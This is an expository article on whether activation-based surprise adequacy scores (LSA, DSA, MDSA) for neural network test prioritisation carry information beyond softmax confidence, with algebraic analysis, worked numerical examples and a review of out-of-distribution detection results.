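# Do activation surprise scores measure more than a neural network's prediction uncertainty?

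## Surprise scores, confidence scores and the rival explanations

A surprise score measures how far a neural network's internal activations on a single test input lie from its activations on the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced the idea in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* as an aid to software testing. They reasoned that a network makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so a good test set should range from familiar to unfamiliar, and testers need a way to measure how unfamiliar each input is. Some inputs are too unfamiliar to be useful, however. If the network classifies animal photographs, a picture of a traffic sign may get a very high surprise score, but testing the network on it is mostly wasted effort.

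These scores are appealing partly because nobody has to label the input first. Labelling is the expensive part of testing a network. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a large image collection that more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries spent about nine years labelling. If a score picks out the probable mistakes among unlabelled inputs, people can label those inputs first.

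A classifier's top class probability is a much simpler number that does that job too, since a low value suggests that the answer is wrong. The network computes its class probabilities from its activations, which surprise scores also use, so surprise might be little more than a slow way of measuring the same uncertainty. Surprise scores are still used, though. *ADEPT* (2026), a framework for measuring how thorough a test set is, includes two of the 2018 scores and a separate criterion based on the boundaries between classes.

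### Activation traces and surprise scores

A classifier network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a fixed function to it and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The last layer produces one raw number, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

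An activation trace is the vector of activation values that a chosen layer, or any other set of neurons, produces for one input. For a layer of 100 neurons, the trace is a point in 100-dimensional space. The training inputs give a cloud of such points, and a new input's surprise depends on where its trace falls relative to that cloud. As Weiss and Tonella (2022) explain in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, testers in practice use one or a few hidden layers, partly to save computation and partly because later layers carry higher-level features. The choice of layer is part of a score's definition, because applying the same formula to different layers measures different things.

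For a classifier, researchers usually compare the new trace only with traces from training inputs that the network puts in the same class. An image can look ordinary compared with the whole training set but still be unusual for a cat.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy, or LSA, starts from a kernel density estimate. Place a small bell-shaped bump over every training trace, add up the bumps and divide by their number. The height of the resulting surface at any point estimates how densely training traces populate that region. With α(x) for the trace of input x, K for the bump and n training inputs x₁ to xₙ:

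f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

A trace in a sparse region has a low density and therefore a high LSA. LSA can be negative, because a density can exceed one, and its absolute size means little outside a single network and layer. To reduce computation, Kim and colleagues drop neurons whose activation hardly varies over the training set.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two straight-line distances, a and b. Distance a runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class. Distance b runs from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class.

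DSA(x) = a / b

If a is 3 and b is 6, DSA is 0.5. If another new trace has the same nearest neighbour but is 9 away from it, its DSA is 1.5. The distance b is measured from the training neighbour, not from the new input, and this affects what the ratio responds to. DSA needs classes, so it does not apply to a network that outputs a continuous value such as a steering angle.

The third score, MDSA, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud while allowing for the cloud's shape:

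MDSA(x) = √[(α(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the training traces and C is their covariance matrix. Suppose the traces have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A departure of 10 units from the mean then counts as 1 along the first direction and 10 along the second. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, tried this variant on a range of image classifiers and note that it needs the least computation of the three, because it uses a mean and a matrix instead of the individual training traces.

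Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, a neighbouring field, use almost the same formula to flag inputs that come from a different source than the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe it as a common method. They take the smallest distance over all classes, whereas software testers usually take the distance to the predicted class. The two fields overlap enough that results from one are relevant to the other.

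Testers also use these scores to judge whole test suites by their surprise coverage. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) defines this as the share of equal-sized intervals that contain at least one test input's score.

### Confidence scores

The competing scores use only the network's output probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the largest output probability, called softmax confidence, as a baseline for detecting both errors and abnormal inputs. Subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score that rises with the expected chance of error, as a surprise score should.

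Other researchers use more of the output. One score is one minus the gap between the top two probabilities, so it is high when those probabilities are close. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all the classes, grows as the probability spreads out. DeepGini, the score named in the title of Feng and colleagues' paper, equals 1 − Σ p², which is the chance that two class labels drawn at random according to the output probabilities differ. All of these scores reach their maximum when every class gets the same probability, although the score based on the top-two gap also reaches it whenever two classes tie for first place.

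Feng and colleagues illustrate DeepGini with four outputs of a three-class network. The table adds the other scores for the same outputs, with entropy calculated using natural logarithms.

| Output probabilities | 1 − largest | 1 − top-two gap | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
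| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The four outputs rank in the same order in every column. This agreement is common but not guaranteed. For example, the output (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more uncertain than (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) by the top-two gap, but less uncertain by the other three scores.

A classifier can assign high softmax confidence to wrong predictions and meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the average top probability was 91%. On real test digits that the network got wrong, the average was 86%. A softmax value of 0.9 therefore shouldn't be read as a 90% chance of being right, but it is still useful for ranking predictions, because correct ones tend to have higher values. Researchers who compare surprise with confidence nearly always compare rankings, so the poor scaling of the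 probabilities doesn't affect the comparison.

### What a surprise score might be tracking

Accounts of what surprise measures differ, sometimes within one paper. The 2018 paper presents it as novelty relative to the training data, but hypothesizes that inputs nearer to class boundaries are more surprising. It also counts success at detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) as evidence that the scores work. In the 2023 article, Kim and colleagues describe surprise as a degree of "out-of-distribution-ness". According to *MetaSel* (2025), which is about choosing test inputs for fine-tuned networks, DSA favours inputs near decision boundaries, while LSA favours those unlike the training data. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) left the relation between surprise, adversarial examples and natural errors to future work.

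That leaves four candidates for what surprise scores measure: closeness to the model's decision boundary, unfamiliarity, adversarial change, and plain low confidence. These overlap a good deal, so a correlation between the scores and any one of them does little to show which one the scores measure. However, some inputs have one of these properties without the others.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's top two classes tie. An input is close to the boundary when a small change to it would flip the prediction. A familiar image can be close to the boundary, such as a digit in ordinary handwriting that this network handles badly.

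Unfamiliar inputs are those that the training data represent poorly, such as corrupted images or objects from a class absent in training. They need not be near a decision boundary. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs. An input that is new to the network also need not produce an unusual activation trace. The same researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and then showed it dogs. The traces for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats because training had not rewarded features that distinguish the two, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the trained classes barely better than chance. A surprise score could therefore track unfamiliarity only in the network's own features,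 which is narrower than unfamiliarity to a person.

Experiments on adversarial examples test different things depending on the strength of the attack. Most attacks make the smallest change that produces an error. As Weiss and Tonella explain in their prioritization study, the wrong class is then only slightly more probable than its rivals, so confidence scores detect these inputs easily. A stronger attack can push the probability of the wrong class close to 100%, and confidence scores then miss the input. LSA is also related to adversarial detection, since Kim and colleagues made it by extending an existing density-based detector of adversarial examples.

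One rival explanation is that surprise scores measure nothing more than low confidence. If a surprise score is high mainly where the output probabilities are spread out, a tester can ignore the activation traces and sort inputs by softmax confidence.

An input on a network's decision boundary is not necessarily ambiguous, though the two properties are easy to confuse. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if and only if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being its correct label. For example, a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 4 is ambiguous even for a perfect reader. This ambiguity comes from the task and is the same for every network, whereas the decision boundary belongs to one trained network and moves with each retraining. An input on the boundary may be ambiguous, have one clear label, or have no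 valid label at all.

They checked how far the two diverge on real data. From the 10,000 MNIST test images, they took the 300 to which an ordinary classifier gave the highest entropy and picked out by hand 18 that looked potentially ambiguous. They regard only a few of those as clearly ambiguous. The other 282 included images that hardly counted as digits, and also plain digits for which the classifier had failed to favour a single class. High output uncertainty on MNIST therefore comes mostly from the model. The selection was subjective, as they say, but so few images looked ambiguous that someone else's selection would probably not reverse the result.

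*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from suboptimal training or configuration of the model, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is present in the true distribution that the model tries to predict. Suitable training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, though the definition also covers a badly chosen architecture, which extra data may not fix. The paper's examples of epistemic uncertainty are a digit on an altered background and a 4 written as a Roman numeral. Both have one correct answer, which a network trained on such images could give. More training data would not help with a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 4. The network would need a more informative input, such as a sharper image or the surrounding digits.

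Of the four candidates, unfamiliarity belongs with epistemic uncertainty. Closeness to the boundary and low confidence can each come from either kind of uncertainty. A softmax output of 0.5 and 0.5, for example, looks the same whether the image is ambiguous or the network is poor. A score that responded to unfamiliar inputs but ignored ambiguous ones would provide information that the softmax output doesn't. Experiments are needed to determine whether LSA, DSA and MDSA behave this way.

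### What "beyond confidence" requires

A surprise score measures something beyond confidence if it separates cases that confidence does not, or if adding it to confidence improves the prediction of errors.

A network might label two images "cat" with the same softmax confidence of 0.9, even though one shows an ordinary cat and the other an airplane. If the surprise score is reliably higher for images like the airplane, it passes the first test. The higher-scoring images have to form a recognisable kind, because a random number would also differ between two inputs of equal confidence without measuring anything.

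The second test is whether the chance of an error given both confidence and surprise differs from the chance given confidence alone. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 inputs and gets 10 wrong. If 8 of the 10 errors are among the 20 most surprising inputs, the error rate is 40% in that group and 2.5% in the rest, a difference that confidence alone would not reveal. If only 2 of the errors are in that group, as expected by chance, surprise adds nothing at this level of confidence.

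A score can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, images with an odd colour cast might get high surprise scores at every level of confidence, even though the network still classifies them correctly. Those scores wouldn't help a tester find errors, but they may be exactly what someone needs to check whether the test data resemble the training data.

The second test also needs to compare the surprise score with the network's full output, not just its largest probability. A score that improves on the largest probability may only be recovering what the other probabilities already show, such as that a runner-up class was close. Error rates also need not fall in a straight line as confidence rises. If the analysis assumes that they do, surprise can get credit for a correction that a better-fitting curve would have made.

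Surprise can perform much worse than confidence at a task and still provide information that confidence does not. Suppose a test set contains 10 errors, and confidence ranks 8 of them near the top while surprise ranks only 3 there. If those 3 include the 2 that confidence missed, surprise is much worse on its own but still useful alongside confidence. Two scores can also perform equally well whether they pick out quite different errors or rank the inputs in almost the same way. We therefore can't tell from a single performance figure for each score whether surprise adds information.

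### AUROC and APFD

Nearly all the evidence comes as one of two such figures. Both measure how well a score sorts a list.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks positive cases, the inputs that should score high, above negative cases, the inputs that should score low. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank positive cases below negative ones, so it still carries information about which group an input belongs to.

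APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, comes from conventional software testing, where the aim is to run the tests that fail as early as possible. For n inputs of which the network misclassifies k, with o₁ to oₖ for the ranks of those k inputs in the list:

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

Suppose there are ten inputs and the misclassified ones are at ranks 1, 2 and 5. The ranks add up to 8, so APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 = 0.78. Every misclassified input counts as a separate fault, so fifty errors with one common cause count as fifty faults.

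That 0.78 is close to the maximum for this list. With three errors among ten inputs, a perfect ranking (errors at ranks 1, 2 and 3) scores only 0.85, and the worst ranking scores 0.15. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that the worst ordering scores 0 and the best scores 1, which turns 0.78 into 0.90. The AUROC of the same list, with errors as the positive cases, is also 0.90, because the error ranks higher in 19 of the 21 pairs of an error and a correct input. Leaving ties aside, rescaled APFD always equals the AUROC for errors, because both depend only on the sum of the error ranks.

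Raw APFD needs more care because its maximum depends on the error rate. For a test set of n inputs with k errors, the maximum is 1 − k/(2n), which is 0.99 at a 2% error rate and 0.80 at 40%. If an experimenter adds corrupted images and the error rate jumps, raw APFD can fall even though the score sorts the inputs as well as before. Raw APFD can still be used to compare two scores on the same test set.

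No such arithmetic can correct for a different choice of positive cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems. For the same softmax score on the same digit classifier, the AUROC was 0.97 with errors as the positive cases, 0.85 with images of typeface characters, and 0.99 with uniform random noise. None of these is the true performance of softmax confidence. In the typeface test, every typeface image counts as a positive whatever the classifier does with it, and an ordinary digit counts as a negative even if the classifier misreads it.

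The right list depends on the task. Weiss and Tonella observe that a tester prioritizing inputs wants the ones the network gets wrong, while someone selecting data for retraining wants inputs that the training set represented poorly. Research has not always distinguished these two tasks. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that four fields work on failure detection, each with its own metrics and baselines. It also criticizes studies that consider failures only on inputs whose correct label has changed or lies outside the known classes, since networks also fail on noisy or distorted images whose label stays the same.

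Li and colleagues argue that feature distances measure whether a trace is far from the training traces, that output probabilities measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and that neither measures whether an input came from a different distribution. This is a strong objection to using these scores to detect a new source of data, but a weaker one to using surprise for testing, because a tester may care about unusual traces or errors regardless of where the input came from. It also implies that a good AUROC on "unusual" inputs has no definite meaning until one knows which inputs the experimenter counted as unusual, and that list can be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar set included a class on which the network had trained. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

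## What the formulas respond to

We can answer part of the question with algebra, without running experiments. Surprise scores and confidence scores are computed from the same activations, so we can derive which changes to an activation trace alter one score but not the other.

### Directions that leave confidence unchanged

In a typical classifier the logits are a linear function of the last hidden layer. Write h for the activation trace in that layer, w_c for the weights of class c, and b_c for a constant called the bias. The logit of class c is then

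z_c = w_cᵀh + b_c

Softmax loses a little more information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The addition multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. For example, logits of 103 and 101 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 1. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and ten logits have nine independent differences.

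In a network with 512 activations in its last hidden layer and ten classes, each of the nine logit differences is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Moving the trace doesn't change any probability if it doesn't change those nine sums, which puts nine linear conditions on the 512 numbers that describe the movement. At least 503 independent directions satisfy these conditions. The trace can move any distance along these directions, or any combination of them, without changing softmax confidence, entropy or DeepGini.

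Moving an activation trace far enough in any direction takes it away from all the training traces. This raises DSA, and it also raises MDSA as long as the covariance matrix used in MDSA has an inverse. LSA rises too, unless the movement involves only neurons that the tester has dropped from the calculation.

Researchers have built images that exploit this. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a score for out-of-distribution detection, splits each trace into a part that determines the logits and a remainder that has no effect on them. It cites earlier work that heavily altered images while confining the change in their traces to the remainder. The resulting images looked like nothing in the training data, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

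The count of 503 holds for the last hidden layer. Activations in an earlier layer reach the logits through further nonlinear steps, so the set of directions with no effect is not fixed. Many networks are piecewise linear, however, so the path to the logits is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. The same counting argument then applies to small changes in the activations, and all but nine directions have no effect on the prediction.

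Two inputs with the same trace at the last hidden layer must have the same probabilities, so that trace contains all the information that determines confidence. A surprise formula may still not use that information. None of the three main scores uses the last layer's weights, except indirectly through the predicted class.

### The term that cancels

A simple statistical model shows how a distance differs from a class probability. The model comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which used it to justify the Mahalanobis distance as a detector of abnormal inputs.

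Suppose that the traces of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean μ_c, and that all the classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a trace h to class c expands into three terms:

D_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term doesn't contain μ_c, so it is the same for every class. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c as

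p(c | h) = exp(−D_c²/2) / Σₖ exp(−D_k²/2)

The shared term puts the factor exp(−hᵀΣ⁻¹h/2) into the numerator and into every part of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax whose logits are linear in h:

z_c = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

Substituting this back into the distance gives

D_c² = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2z_c

In this idealised case, then, the squared distance to the predicted class is a term that softmax discards, minus twice the winning logit.

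Suppose two activations are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and their means are (1, 0) for class A and (−1, 0) for class B.

| Trace | Distance to A | Distance to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (1, 5) | 5 | 5.39 | 0.88 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.998 |

Moving from A's centre towards B, to (0, 0), raises the distance and lowers the confidence. If all real inputs departed from their class this way, surprise would measure only low confidence. Moving from A's centre to (1, 5) raises the distance much more but leaves the confidence at 0.88. Moving away from B, to (3, 0), raises both distance and confidence. So distance and uncertainty can change in opposite directions, even along the one direction that affects the probabilities. How well they correlate in practice depends on where real traces fall.

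Lee and colleagues also suggested that the traces of a network trained with softmax might be Gaussian, since Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax. But many other distributions lead to the same softmax, so the traces need not be Gaussian. If every class density is multiplied by the same function of h and renormalized, the class probabilities keep the same form, because the biases absorb the rescaling constants. Training on labels therefore determines how the classes compare at each point, but not how densely the traces fill the space.

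They also supported this with an experiment in which they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. This classifier was about as accurate as the softmax on three image datasets. But choosing the nearest mean also compares classes, so the shared term cancels there too. The experiment therefore supports only the part of the distance that the softmax already captures.

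Software testers usually fit MDSA separately to each predicted class, which departs from this model. Each class then has its own covariance, so the first term is no longer shared and the subtraction above no longer works. The argument from directions still holds because it doesn't depend on how the traces are distributed.

LSA behaves much like a distance when a trace is far from the training data. The density estimate there comes mostly from the nearest of the small Gaussian bumps, so its negative logarithm is roughly half the squared distance to that bump's centre, measured in bump widths, plus a constant.

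### A worked example with DSA

DSA depends on individual training traces, so the Gaussian model doesn't describe it. For example, a last hidden layer might have two activations, a₁ and a₂, with training traces (2, 0) and (3, 0) for class A, and (−2, 0) and (−3, 0) for class B. The logits are a₁ for A and −a₁ for B, so the decision boundary is the line a₁ = 0, and a₂ has no effect on the output.

Let P be a new input with trace (0.2, 0). Its logits are 0.2 and −0.2, so the network predicts A with a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60. The nearest A trace to P is (2, 0), which is 1.8 away. The nearest B trace to (2, 0) is (−2, 0), which is 4 away from it. DSA is therefore 1.8/4 = 0.45.

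Let Q have the trace (2, 6). Its logits are 2 and −2, which gives a confidence of 0.98. Its nearest A trace is again (2, 0), at a distance of 6, so DSA is 6/4 = 1.5.

Someone who sorts by confidence checks P first, while someone using DSA starts with Q. The example doesn't show which order is better, because Q might be an odd-looking but clear member of class A, or an object that belongs to neither class.

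An input can also get a moderately high DSA if its trace is far from the other traces of its class, on the side away from the decision boundary. A trace at (5, 0) is 2 away from the nearest trace of its own class, at (3, 0), which is 5 away from the nearest B trace. The input's DSA is therefore 2/5 = 0.4, almost as high as P's, even though the network's confidence on this input is 0.99995.

Now suppose that the training data had also produced the traces (0.3, 0) for A and (−0.3, 0) for B, with the same weights in the last layer. P is now only 0.1 from an A trace, and that trace is 0.6 from the nearest B trace. P's DSA falls from 0.45 to 0.17. Its confidence stays at 0.60, because confidence depends on the weights and on P alone. P has become a familiar hard case, close to the boundary but also close to something in the training data. Q's DSA meanwhile rises to 2.61, because a B trace now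 lies 2.3 from its neighbour instead of 4. (In practice, training on extra examples would move the weights as well. The comparison is between two networks that happen to share a last layer.)

In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) worried about this dependence on single traces. A test input near a noisy training example gets a misleadingly low DSA, so they tried leaving the most surprising training inputs out of the reference set. Because the example puts a new trace right beside P, it probably exaggerates the problem. Kim and colleagues found that scores computed from only 10% of the training data correlate very closely with scores computed from all of it.

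### DSA and the class boundary

According to Kim and colleagues, comparing the two distances in DSA gives a sense of how close an input is to the class boundary. P and Q are a counterexample. Q is ten times as far from the boundary as P, yet its DSA is more than three times as high. This happens because the denominator is a distance measured from the training neighbour. P and Q have the same neighbour and therefore the same denominator, so their scores differ only because of their distances to that neighbour, regardless of direction.

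*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019), which compares ways to choose test inputs, uses a different denominator for DSA. In the formula printed in the April 2019 preprint, the denominator is the distance from the new input itself to the nearest training trace of another class. This gives 1.8/2.2 = 0.82 for P and 6/7.21 = 0.83 for Q.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
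| Softmax confidence | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| DSA, four training traces | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| DSA, six training traces | 0.17 | 2.61 |
| April 2019 ratio, four training traces | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| April 2019 ratio, six training traces | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The April ratio equals 1 when the nearest trace of the predicted class and the nearest trace of another class are equally far away. That makes it a better measure of closeness to a boundary, but the ratio also approaches 1 far out along a₂, where both distances are large and nearly equal. This is why Q, a confident prediction far from the boundary, scores about the same as P.

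Ma and colleagues probably tested the same score as everyone else. Their November 2019 journal manuscript has the original denominator, although the sentence introducing it still describes surprising inputs as those closer to other classes. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella also print the original denominator. They tested their own faster program against the code that Kim and colleagues had released and found the two functionally equivalent. The April formula looks like a slip that the November manuscript corrected, so it is not a good reason to discount the results for DSA.

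Both manuscripts also print LSA without the negative logarithm. As written, the formula gives a density, which falls as inputs become more unusual, so it would reverse the ranking. This too is probably a notation error, but anyone reusing the formula would need to restore the negative logarithm.

Low values of the original DSA do carry some information about boundaries. If a and b are the two distances, as before, a DSA below 0.5 means that b is more than twice a. Every trace of another class is at least b away from the training neighbour, so it is at least b − a away from the new input, which is more than a. The training trace closest to the input therefore belongs to the predicted class. This means an input with a DSA below 0.5 can't sit midway between the training traces of two classes, but an input with a high DSA doesn't necessarily sit there either.

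Even this guarantee concerns the training traces, not the network's decision boundary. With six training traces, P has a DSA of only 0.17 even though it is still 0.2 from the line where the prediction flips.

### Do real inputs differ in the ignored directions?

The algebra shows that surprise and confidence can diverge, but whether they do on real inputs depends on what the network has learned and which inputs it receives. Real traces might vary only slightly in the 503 directions, or vary there in step with the logits. A distance would then just be an indirect measure of confidence.

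Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, came close to testing this directly. They took a network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, with 512 activations in its final features, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds perpendicular directions in the space of traces and orders them by how much the training traces vary along each. The first nine directions accounted for about 70% of the variance. A simple classifier that used only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one that used all 512. A classifier that used only the other 503 reached 20.5%, when guessing would give 10%. (The split into 9 and 503 matches the count for softmax, though they describe their choice of nine as arbitrary.)

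The Mahalanobis distance splits neatly along these directions. If yᵢ is the displacement of a trace along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the training traces along it, then

D² = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ

Dividing by the variance gives the most weight to directions in which the training traces hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the sum over different sets of directions and used each version to tell CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The full distance had an AUROC of 0.939. The 503 minor directions, which are nearly useless for naming the class, matched it on their own with 0.941, while the nine major directions alone had 0.881. Lee and colleagues report 0.899 for softmax confidence on the same pair of image collections, which is close to the result for the nine major directions.

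The class labels also mattered little. The distance from the overall mean of the training traces, which ignores class, gave 0.939 again. This agrees with the algebra, in which the term that softmax discards does not depend on class.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the minor directions still carry some information about the class, as the 20.5% accuracy shows, so they are not exactly the directions that softmax ignores. Second, house numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so a large departure in some direction is expected. An ordinary test image that the network misclassifies may show no such departure.

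Wang and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using the actual last-layer weights of a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. They measured the angle between each trace and the space that affects the logits, which grows with the share of the trace that can't influence the prediction. When the unfamiliar images were pictures of textures, the angle alone had an AUROC of 0.955, higher than the scores based on logits or probabilities. Their residual score, the distance from a trace to the subspace in which the training traces vary most, did better still.

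These scores were weaker on nature photographs from iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the missing class information, because such photographs call for fine distinctions between similar classes. Their answer was to combine both sources. The ViM score ranks inputs in the same order as

α × residual − log Σ_c exp(z_c)

where α is a constant that brings the two parts to the same scale. As *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) puts it, the score is large when the residual is large and the logits are small. Over four sets of unfamiliar images ViM averaged 0.909, while the best of the earlier methods averaged 0.866. That would be hard to explain if the residual merely repeated what the logits contain.

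Kamoi and Kobayashi also combined their distance from the overall mean with ODIN, a refined form of softmax confidence, but the results were less consistent. They set the weights using one kind of unfamiliar image and tested on others. In one test with a CIFAR-10 network, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.903, the distance had 0.929, and the two together had 0.988. In another, with a CIFAR-100 network, adding ODIN lowered the distance's AUROC from 0.851 to 0.700. Combining scores can make detection worse when the weights are set on the wrong examples, even if the scores contain different information.

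On real images, then, the extra directions do help to recognise unfamiliar data. But all of these experiments count images from another source as the positive cases, so they don't show whether the same directions help to find mistakes.

Kim and colleagues drop neurons with little variance from LSA, by default those below 10⁻⁵, reasoning that they add little to the density estimate. If unfamiliarity shows up best where variance is small, this filter may remove the most useful part of the trace, but not necessarily, because a direction with little variance can be a mixture of neurons that each vary a lot and so pass the filter. Kim and colleagues report that DSA and MDSA, which don't need the filter, can still benefit from it.

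### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar traces

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps a new kind of input onto activations that it also produces for training inputs, as with the dogs whose traces overlapped with those of cats. In the extreme case, the new input has exactly the same trace as a training input, so every score computed from that layer is the same for both. If the layer is the last hidden layer, the output probabilities are also the same. A better distance formula can't separate the two inputs, but using a different layer might.

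In a related case, Kim and colleagues made adversarial examples from handwritten digits with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes that cause an error, and computed LSA on the last hidden layer. The AUROC for telling altered digits from untouched ones was 0.38, so the altered digits tended to be less surprising than ordinary test digits. This shows that a manipulated image can end up in a denser part of the training cloud than an unaltered one, though it is not feature collapse in the strict sense because an altered digit isn't a new kind of object. The result was also unusual, as only 15 of the 736 combinations of score, layer, network and attack that they tried gave an AUROC below 0.5.

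Neural collapse, despite its similar name, is different because it concerns the training traces. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pattern that many classifiers show late in training, typically once they make almost no errors on the training data. The traces of each class move closer to their mean, and the class means become equally distant from their common centre and from each other. The weights of each class line up with its mean, and the network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the input's trace.

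One can work out what the surprise formulas become in the limit. All the training traces of a class now sit at a single point, and all these points are equally far from one another, so the denominator of DSA is the same for every input. DSA is then just the ordinary distance to the mean of the predicted class, divided by a constant. Measuring traces from the common centre, the square of that distance is

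‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μ_cᵀh + ‖μ_c‖²

The last term is the same for all classes. The middle term is a multiple of the logit without its bias, because the weights point along the class mean. The remaining term, ‖h‖², is the squared length of the trace. As in the Gaussian case, the result is a logit plus a term common to all classes. Neural collapse doesn't by itself turn DSA into a confidence score, because a new input's trace can still be far from every class mean in a direction that doesn't affect the softmax output. Such a trace may stand out more clearly when the training traces are so tightly packed.

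MDSA does worse in this limit. When the traces of a class stop varying, their covariance matrix has no inverse, so the distance is undefined. This already happens in the example with P and Q, because a₂ is zero in every training trace. Near the limit, the formula divides by variances close to zero, so tiny and possibly accidental departures from the class mean can dominate the score.

### The length of the trace and the choice of layer

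Doubling every activation in the trace h quadruples the common term hᵀΣ⁻¹h but only doubles the part of each logit that depends on h. An input can therefore get a large distance simply because its activations are large across the whole layer.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found this effect in modern image networks. In one ImageNet network, trace length varied far more, both between and within classes, than a Gaussian model with a shared covariance would predict. Images with longer traces got larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they came from a familiar source. Many of the unfamiliar images had short traces, so their distances were too small to flag them as unfamiliar.

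Müller and Hein set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed as familiar. At that threshold, 58.2% of unfamiliar images also passed in this network, compared with 31.3% in a slightly less accurate network whose traces fit the Gaussian model well. A network's accuracy is thus a poor guide to how well a distance computed on its traces detects unfamiliar images.

Images of a single plain colour are the most awkward failures for the Mahalanobis distance. A person would see at once that they are unlike the training photographs, but they often produce small activations and hence short traces, so the distance often fails to flag them. Confidence might detect them better, because the logits shrink towards the biases as the activations shrink towards zero, and if the biases are nearly equal, the output probabilities spread out across the classes.

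Müller and Hein divide each trace by its length before computing anything, which keeps only its direction. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. It also brought the variances of the different classes closer together in the networks where they had differed most, and changed nothing in the one that already fitted the shared-covariance model. Since dividing by length removes information, the gain means that differences in length had hurt detection more than they helped. Müller and Hein used the distance to the nearest class with a shared covariance, so their results don't establish whether MDSA as testers compute it would gain as much.

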